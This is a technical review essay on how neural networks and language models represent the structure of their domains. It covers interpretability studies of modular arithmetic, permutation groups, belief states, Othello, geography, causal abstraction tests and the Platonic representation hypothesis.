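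*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) unifies the accounts with a more abstract description. It compares the network's method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. In a network, the neurons of each frequency similarly narrow the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the output layer combines the sets. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve. Their description covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it does not specify how a network computes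 each set. Two networks can therefore share an algorithm at this level and still have different representations in a given layer.

### Permutations

Addition modulo p forms a group, which is a set with an operation that can always be undone and that satisfies a few other rules. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S₅, whose operation is to do one rearrangement after another. The order of the rearrangements matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

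Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks compose permutations much as they add numbers, with matrices in place of rotations. A representation of the permutation group is a homomorphism ρ that assigns each permutation a matrix, so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). A network could look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

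In a network trained on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, two maps that preserve composition explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. One is the sign map, which sends a permutation to 1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and to −1 otherwise. It merges the 120 permutations into two classes, so it is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. The other sends each permutation to a different four-by-four matrix, so it is an isomorphism onto its image. The maps a network learned varied considerably with its random starting point, so even networks that solve the same task perfectly may preserve its structure through different maps.

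*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. The input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. For example, the first permutation's contribution to one neuron might depend only on which of five positions a certain object occupied. The two permutations' contributions cancelled when their product sent, say, 1 to 5. There are 25 such combinations of object and position, and together they identify every permutation in S₅. The permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset, and the paper argued that the network computes with cosets, not by multiplying matrices.

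In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that largely reconciles the two accounts. The four-by-four matrices for S₅ permute a fixed set of five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron that measures where one of these vectors ends up can take only five values. The permutations that give the same value form a coset, so the matrices and the cosets describe the same weights.

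They also put this explanation to a stricter test than explained variance by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of permutations. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the S₅ networks, three times faster than trying every pair. For the other 55 per cent, the explanation either leaves something out or fits too loosely to prove that accuracy. The earlier explanations alone yielded no useful guarantee. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since explained theoretically how training produces such matrix maps in two-layer networks, for any finite group.

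### Beliefs about a hidden state

A network may also have to infer the items of its domain from indirect evidence. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An ideal predictor of the symbols tracks the probability of each hidden state and updates these probabilities, called its belief state, after every symbol. Probability theory determines which belief state each sequence of symbols should produce, so a tester can look for those belief states in a network's activations.

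*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Call its three states A, B and C. At first each has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. State B always emits 1 and state C does so half the time, so the machine was twice as likely to have been in B. It has since moved on one state, so the belief about its current state is now 2/3 for C and 1/3 for A. If the next symbol is 0, the belief becomes 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B. A 0 and a 1 are now equally likely to come next, as they were at the start, but the probabilities of longer sequences have changed. For example, the next two symbols could both have been 0 at the start, but that is now impossible.

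With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from such machines, then fitted a linear map plus a shift from the activations to the beliefs. For a machine called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs reproduced the fractal on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

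In a second machine, many beliefs imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variance in the distances between the network's representations of those beliefs, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained 31 per cent.

Each experiment has a weakness that the other lacks. In Mess3, the belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, which the network was trained to output, so the fractal may reflect those probabilities. In the second machine, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities, but there are only 36 belief states, and the linear map was fitted to the activations of all layers joined together. With so few states and so many dimensions, the linear map itself may produce the matching distances. The result still shows that the network distinguishes beliefs that it doesn't need to distinguish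 to predict the next symbol.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected both weaknesses and extended the test to ordinary language models. They gave six open models, the largest of them Qwen3.5-9B, prompts of 20,000 letters produced by 40 machines, most of them invented for the study. They fitted a linear map on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, the map explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the beliefs. Testing on held-out positions is essential because Qwen's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a linear map could fit 1,000 positions to almost any targets.

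For two families of machines, Wing and Strata, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did. The size of this advantage also varied across machines much as theory predicts, with correlations mostly between 0.85 and 1. This is the best evidence so far that the activations contain beliefs and not just predictions.

In another control, Balcells and colleagues gave the models letters with no pattern, or letters that each depended only on the one before. They then tested whether a linear probe could still recover from the activations what an ideal predictor would believe after seeing the last few letters. The probe did surprisingly well for three of the four families of machines. This suggests that part of the high scores comes from models merely keeping a record of recent letters, from which a linear probe can recover much of what the ideal predictor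 would believe. Scores were still higher on the real sequences for most machines.

The models' own predictions were also less accurate than the decoded beliefs would allow. Within each family, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. The activations seem to contain more information than the model's output reflects. However, moving the activations towards a different belief shifted the predictions accordingly.

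The ideal map from histories to beliefs sends many histories to the same belief. The language models approximate this map up to a linear transformation, though their vectors also contain a good deal of other information. "Approximate homomorphism" therefore describes the result better than "isomorphism".

The tester also has to decide which hidden states to write down, because different machines can produce the same symbols. A machine with two states can produce 010101..., but so can a cycle of four states. Merging the states of the larger machine that have the same future gives a homomorphism onto the smaller one. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies whether such maps still exist when two machines behave almost identically. For machines in general, they may not exist, even approximately. But if the states are vectors and the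 behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest machines for nearly identical behaviours match, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds, under mild conditions, for machines whose next state is determined by the current state and the latest symbol, as a belief is. A tester who uses the smallest machine of either type therefore has a stable target, but if any machine that generates the data is acceptable, there may be several incompatible ones.

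### Othello boards

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. They trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained one. Linear probes on the trained network had an error rate of about 20 per cent.

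*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes do work well if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. As with multiplication, the structure was already there, but the tester had described the domain in the wrong terms.

These probes show that the board can be read from the vectors, but not which boards the network treats as similar. To investigate this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) trained Othello models on small new tasks and observed how they generalised. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. When trained to reconstruct boards, they often got the squares wrong but the legal moves right. This fits a homomorphism that merges boards with the same legal moves better than it fits an isomorphism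 with the board. A probe can still succeed on such a network, because it needs only some trace of each square, however little that trace affects how the network generalises.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that their board features were highly similar. This is evidence that the models agree with one another, but it doesn't show that their representations are isomorphic to the game, because models that all failed to distinguish the same boards would also agree.

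### Places, dates and colours

Language models learn geography and history only from text, so any match with real distances and dates is more surprising. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events. In the largest Llama-2 model, the probe explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world. According to Williams, events also lie in chronological order along certain directions in activation space.

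Gurnee and Tegmark also left out whole countries when they fitted the probe, which then put places in those countries in roughly the right part of the map but not at their true coordinates. The models therefore preserve the broad layout of the world, such as which places lie north or east of others, but the test does not establish an isometry. A linear probe also picks out only a few directions from thousands, and distances between the full vectors may depend mostly on other features, such as whether a name belongs to a city or a mountain.

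More recent studies look at the shape the vectors form, which is often curved. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several language models represent whole numbers on a helix. The helix combines a straight line for the size of the number with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A linear probe for size would find the line but miss the circles. Karkada and colleagues' theory of why months form a circle also explains why historical years form a smooth curve and why cities' latitudes and longitudes can be decoded linearly.

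Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that when a representation lies on a curve, distance in the domain corresponds to the length of the shortest path along that curve, as it does on the ring of weekdays. A test that uses straight-line distances may therefore reject an isometry that exists along the curve.

The evidence for colour words is only a correlation. Williams reports that Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between perceived colour and the representations in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from 2018 to 2020 that had learned only from text. Similar colours tend to have similar vectors, but this result does not show that the models preserve any particular relation, such as "lighter than" or "between red and yellow", across all colours.

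### Tropical cyclones

For physical systems, the laws of physics provide further relations to check. Taken literally, the linear match that Yao and colleagues require between a network's vector and a cyclone's pressure and wind is too strict for a general-purpose network, because it leaves almost no room in the vector for anything else, such as the texture of the clouds. Their tests use three weaker conditions that follow from the definition:

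- A linear map must recover a storm's central pressure from the vector for a satellite image.
- The same map, applied to images taken three hours apart, must recover the change in pressure.
- The recovered winds must show the effect of latitude. At the same central pressure, storms near the equator have stronger winds than storms farther away.

A network must meet all three to be isomorphic to the storm in this sense, but meeting them does not guarantee that it is.

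The dataset TC-Bench was assembled from records of 3,928 cyclones between 1980 and 2024. Networks such as DINOv3 and CLIP were tested on it without further training. On all three tests, errors were much larger for intense storms, those with a pressure below 980 hectopascals. For example, the error in the effect of latitude on wind rose from about 20 per cent in moderate storms to about 55 per cent in intense ones. The vectors for intense storms also varied in fewer directions, and in DINOv3 their effective number of dimensions was about 60 per cent lower.

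Intense storms are rarer and look more alike, so the data or the probe might explain the gap. To test this, Yao and colleagues weighted intense and moderate storms equally and tried nonlinear probes, which showed the same gap. A network they trained from scratch to estimate pressure made smaller errors on the intense storms than the probes on general-purpose networks did. The images therefore contain information about pressure that the general-purpose networks largely discard.

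## Checking that the network uses the structure it contains

A network's vectors can match the structure of a domain even if nothing later in the network depends on the match. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives an example from the brain. Neurons differ slightly in colour, so there may be a way to pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that the darker neuron always goes with the heavier object. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so this match doesn't affect what the brain does.

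To test whether a network uses a structure it contains, a tester can change the vectors and see whether the output changes as the domain implies. A tester who can't access the vectors can instead give the network tasks that are hard to do well without the structure.

### When a match explains success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea argues that a structural match counts as representation only if the system exploits it, so that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at a task. A common example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. In several models of route planning, the brain uses this co-firing to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the rat finds short routes because the pattern of co-firing matches the layout of its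 surroundings.

Williams applies this condition to language models and splits it into two requirements. Later processing must respond to the relation among the vectors, and the model must succeed because that relation matches the domain. The first requirement can be met without the second. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

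Williams cites a 2024 study of capital cities by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence that language models respond to relations among their vectors. In the study, certain layers added a vector that changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the prompt was about China produced "Beijing". Often the vector only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of next words, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

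On Shea's account, what counts as success depends on what training reinforced. Language models first learn to predict the next token of a text, whether or not the text is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, but it would correctly predict what people write. Many models then receive further training on human ratings of their answers, which rewards true answers more directly.

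A representation may therefore match the world only because it matches text, as may be the case for colour words. Williams suggests testing this with cases where text and the world may differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. A tester could shift the vectors for countries and cities to fit the real capitals more closely, or to fit the most common pairs in text, and see which change improves the model's predictions more.

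Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the vectors for cities along them. Moving a vector away from the city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and moving it closer helped slightly, so the models do respond to these directions. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not test the rival structure, and that they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the models use a match with geography or with the way people write about places.

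### Intervening on the representation

A tester can use the alignment map between a representation and its domain to work out how to change the representation. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as a ring and correctly completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday". If the tester moves the vector for Monday one step round the ring, to Tuesday's position, the answer should become "Thursday". If it stays "Wednesday", the model is not using the ring for this task, however well the ring matches the calendar.

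The theory of causal abstraction extends this test from one variable to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* writes this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

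Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω turns i into an intervention on the algorithm, Run gives the values of all variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation has the same form as the homomorphism equation, with interventions as the operations.

A simplified version of an example from the same paper shows how this works. The task is to look at two pairs of symbols and decide whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching symbols or both contain different ones. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. A small network can do the same for inputs x₁ to x₄ that are each 0 or 1. Its four neurons compute

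max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons add up to 0 if the first pair matches and to 1 if it doesn't, and the other two do the same for the second pair. The output is the absolute difference between the two sums, so 0 means "yes" and 1 means "no".

We can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match. We then replace the values of the first two neurons with those from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair differs.

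| | Before | Intervention | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Neurons 0, 0, 0, 0. Output 0 | → copy in 1, 0 → | Neurons 1, 0, 0, 0. Output 1 |
| | ↓ translate | | ↓ translate |
| Algorithm | Both pairs match. Answer "yes" | → set the first pair to "different" → | Only the second pair matches. Answer "no" |

Both routes from the top left to the bottom right end with "no". If the two routes agree for every such swap, the network implements the algorithm in this sense.

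Trained networks rarely keep each variable in a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same task and found no such groups for the algorithm's variables, but they did find the variables after rotating a layer's activations. Researchers find such rotations with distributed alignment search. They apply an alignment map, here the rotation, to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, undo the map and let the network continue. They train the map to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on held-out examples that lead to the algorithm's answer.

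### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
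- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between runs on actual inputs. Roughly, the proof works because the alignment map can run the algorithm itself. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and write them into separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can output activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. Newman's objection about relations applies here to computations.

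Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, and for the task with two pairs they reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. They then tried language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. With a flexible enough map, it fitted randomly initialised Pythia models almost perfectly at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training.

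Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But a tester who allows only linear maps has to assume that the network encodes its variables linearly. Some networks don't, so the test may miss the algorithm they use. Allowing unrestricted maps removes that assumption, but the test will then find algorithms that the network doesn't use.

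Even with a linear alignment map, a network can pass a test for a rule it doesn't have. In a thought experiment from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model correctly chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. An added neuron records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but connects to nothing later, so the model behaves exactly as before. The alignment map then picks out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along this direction from "The woman" into "The man" raises the gender neuron by 1, but it also moves the activations by 1 in the verb direction. If that is far enough to make the verb plural, the model will pass a test for the absurd rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

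The researchers found such a map in an ordinary Pythia model, without adding a neuron. It consisted of a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. The same kind of map also seemed to locate the step of carrying a one in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry and adding 18 and 11 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Copying like this often worked. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that Llama hardly needs those dimensions to add, but it doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use them, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Researchers who report that such copying works should also report what happens when they remove the structure.

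Another response to the dilemma is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps fit it, which seems to reflect something it had learned. But researchers haven't agreed on how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and the older debate about how powerful a probe should be didn't settle this. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. These precautions make contrived maps less likely to pass, but don't rule them out.

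Testing whether the map generalises is more promising. In the *Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* experiments, the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. A map that stores answers for particular names will fail this way, whereas one that captures how the network tracks the order of names should work on new ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm for its task, but argues that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour well only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. This seems the best reply, because a tester can check those predictions without first settling how networks encode information.

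### Tests of behaviour alone

Some tests of structure need only a model's outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

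A model that has learned none of a game's structure can still do well on a test that checks only whether its next move is legal. Imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random will choose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. They used three kinds of route: the shortest, the shortest after random changes to street lengths, and random walks.

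| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. The compression score is the share of pairs of routes ending in the same state for which the model allowed the same continuations after both routes. Recall is the share of continuations possible from one state but not another that the model allowed after the first state and not the second.

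The low distinction scores of the models trained on shortest routes are weak evidence of a bad map. Training on shortest routes would lead a model to give legal but roundabout turns almost no probability, even if it represented the streets correctly. The random-walk model's compression score is stronger evidence. That model was trained on many kinds of routes, and the current intersection could be decoded from its vectors almost perfectly, yet for half the pairs of routes ending at the same intersection, it allowed different continuations.

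The researchers also drew the street map implied by that model's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much better map, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

Flaws in a model's map can make its directions fail after a detour. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn. The model trained on random walks also had a flawed map, but it had no trouble until detours were very frequent. It still succeeded 74 per cent of the time when the chance of a detour at each turn was 75 per cent.

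Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a model of planetary orbits as they had tested their Othello models, by training it on a small new task. No learning method can generalise well from a few examples under every possible rule, so the way a model generalises shows which rules it is biased towards. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen, then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have been able to use these examples to predict other forces correctly. Its predictions were poor, and a search for the formula that best described them produced a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

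A network could predict planetary orbits accurately by continuing the curve, without computing any force. Kepler likewise described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A test of whether the network has learned Newtonian mechanics therefore needs a task that can't be solved from the curve alone, such as predicting forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, represented by a vector that started out random. The vectors for neighbouring intervals were therefore unrelated at first, and training only partly put them in order. The best linear map from the vectors to the coordinates explained 86 per cent of the variance, and it turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy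 clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which a model can't work out without accurate positions.

Transformers learned to fit ellipses when Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training. When they also limited the model to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force. This is possible because, under Newton's laws, a planet's last two positions determine the next one over short intervals. The 2025 result therefore shows that one model had not acquired the mechanics, but it doesn't show that transformers can't acquire them.

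### When geometry misstates the computation

A network can also rely heavily on a structure that barely shows in its geometry. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to compute two independent features of its input. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was a complicated non-linear function. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

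Many common analyses treat variance as a sign of importance, so they largely miss the hard feature. The top principal components show clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in two networks, rates this network as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features can even be rated less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

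This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features also allow more varied solutions. For example, to compute "exactly one of A and B is true", one network might use a neuron for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A", which gives the same vector when both are true as when neither is. Another network might use neurons for "A or B" and "A and B", which separates those two cases but merges "only A" with "only B". Both networks compute the same function, but neither representation can be converted fully into the other.

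Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the right answer. A toy version, far too simple to be secure, encrypts the numbers 0 to 5 as powers of 3 modulo 7: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two codes modulo 7 gives the code for the sum of their numbers modulo 6. The code therefore preserves this addition exactly, even though it scrambles the numbers' order and spacing.

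Homomorphic encryption schemes can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications on data encoded to resist deciphering. A network that worked this way would preserve the structure of its domain, but comparing distances or using linear probes might not reveal it. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why brains and trained networks tend to have simpler representations.

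Interventions are of limited help in finding hidden features, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same variance-based tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of others. To find everything a network relies on, Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing its behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features fail to explain.

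The same bias could make networks look more alike than they are. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separate networks may have similar representations mainly because the easiest features dominate them all, whether or not those features matter most to what the networks compute. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that limits on what systems can learn and compute efficiently lead them towards the same representations.

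## What the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts, and from which assumptions

Huh and colleagues measured how alike networks are, and also worked out what networks would converge on in a simplified world. There, a network trained only on images and one trained only on words end up with the same kernel, the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, because both tables record how often events occur together. The assumptions behind this result hold only roughly for real pictures and text. Newer theories drop some of them and add others.

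### From events to a shared kernel

The derivation starts from three assumptions:

- The world is a sequence of discrete events, drawn from some unknown probability distribution.
- Each modality observes events one-to-one. Every event has exactly one picture and one word, and every picture or word belongs to exactly one event.
- Each network is a contrastive learner. It receives pairs of observations, some "positive" (made close together in time) and some "negative" (drawn independently), and learns to tell which are which. Its score for a pair is the inner product of the two vectors.

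The best score a contrastive learner can give is the logarithm of the odds that a pair is positive. These odds are the share of positive pairs times P(a, b), divided by the share of negative pairs times P(a)P(b). Here P(a, b) is the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and P(a) is the probability of a on its own. Taking the logarithm gives

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c, where PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ).

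Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often. The constant c depends only on the ratio of positive to negative pairs in training.

Replacing each event with its own picture or its own word doesn't change any probability, so PMI is the same for events, pictures and words. Each network's kernel is therefore the same table of PMI values plus a constant. The squared distance between two vectors is K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b), so the constant cancels. This means the two networks should have exactly the same distances, making their representations isometric. This is a much stronger prediction than the agreement on nearest neighbours that Huh and colleagues mainly looked for in real networks.

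### A world of three events

Suppose that the weather in a town is always drizzle, downpour or sunshine, and that a positive pair consists of two neighbouring hours. Out of every 16 such pairs, the combinations occur this often:

| | Drizzle | Downpour | Sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Downpour | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sunshine | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

It drizzles a quarter of the time, so two independent hours would both be drizzle in 1 case out of 16. Neighbouring hours are both drizzle in 2 out of 16, twice as often. With logarithms to base 2, which only rescale the kernel, the PMI is 1. The other entries follow in the same way:

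| | Drizzle | Downpour | Sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Downpour | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sunshine | −1 | −1 | 0.58 |

Suppose a webcam takes one of three pictures each hour, and someone writes "drizzle", "downpour" or "sunshine" in a diary. Counting neighbouring pictures gives the same sixteenths as counting neighbouring words, so the two kernels are the same.

A network also needs vectors that have these inner products, and such vectors don't always exist. If half the training pairs are positive, c is 0, and drizzle and downpour are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Sunshine must have an inner product of −1 with both, so its squared length must be at least 2, but the table gives 0.58. If two thirds of the pairs are positive, c is 1, and the vectors (1.41, 0, 0) for drizzle, (0.71, 1.22, 0) for downpour and (0, 0, 1.26) for sunshine fit. Huh and colleagues proved that suitable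 vectors exist for some constant if each event occurs with itself sufficiently more often than with others. They call this condition somewhat strict and expect that networks can converge without an exact fit.

Suppose the diarist now writes "rain" for both drizzle and downpour. Half of all hours are then labelled "rain", as are both hours in 6 out of 16 neighbouring pairs, so the PMI of "rain" with itself is 0.58.

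| Pair of hours | PMI of the pictures | PMI of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Drizzle and drizzle | 1 | 0.58 |
| Drizzle and downpour | 0 | 0.58 |
| Drizzle and sunshine | −1 | −1 |
| Sunshine and sunshine | 0.58 | 0.58 |

No constant turns one column into the other. Drizzle and downpour have the same vector in the text network, but the squared distance between them in the image network is 2.

### What the networks would share

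In the simplified world, a network's representation is isomorphic to a table of pairwise statistics. The vectors encode how often drizzle occurs next to sunshine, compared with chance, but not what drizzle is made of or what causes it. If a dog had three moods that followed one another with the same frequencies as the weather, a network trained on those moods would have the same kernel. Huh and colleagues accept this reading and allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning".

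The table also leaves out patterns that appear only across three or more events, and it doesn't record which event in a pair came first, so the kernel can't show that lightning precedes thunder. In this derivation, therefore, "a shared statistical model of reality" is a model of which events tend to occur near each other.

Huh and colleagues illustrated the idea with colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and computed the PMI of every pair of colours. They placed the colours in three dimensions so that colours with a high PMI lay close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into sentences such as "This color is red" and laid out the colours using the distances between the vectors that two text models produced. After rotation, shifting, scaling and mirroring, both layouts roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

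This is a good example of two kinds of data carrying the same structure, probably because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface. But it covers only 20 colour words, and the evidence is how similar the plots look. The image layout also came directly from the PMI table, so it doesn't show that an image network would learn the same layout.

### When one modality lacks information

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that one kind of data may not convey all the information in another, and the word "rain" is a small example. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. A text may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis for real data, in which the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each network limit how closely two representations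 align.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a test using photographs with long, detailed captions, which a language model shortened to various lengths. Representations of the longer captions aligned better with those of image networks. This fits the idea that the information shared by text and image caps their alignment, although longer texts might also give steadier vectors for other reasons. The cap applies to most pairs of captions and pictures, since most captions fit many pictures and most pictures can be captioned in many ways.

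### Three pressures towards convergence

The derivation describes the best possible solution for contrastive learners. It doesn't show that other networks, such as language models that predict the next token, have the same best solution, or that training finds it. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that might still make networks converge.

Training on more tasks is one reason to expect networks to converge, because fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, but more than one may still remain. If each task's output is computed from its own weighted sums of the representation, any invertible linear transformation of the representation works equally well for every task, because the weights can be changed to undo it. Adding more such tasks never removes these alternatives, and the distances between inputs can differ greatly from one alternative to another.

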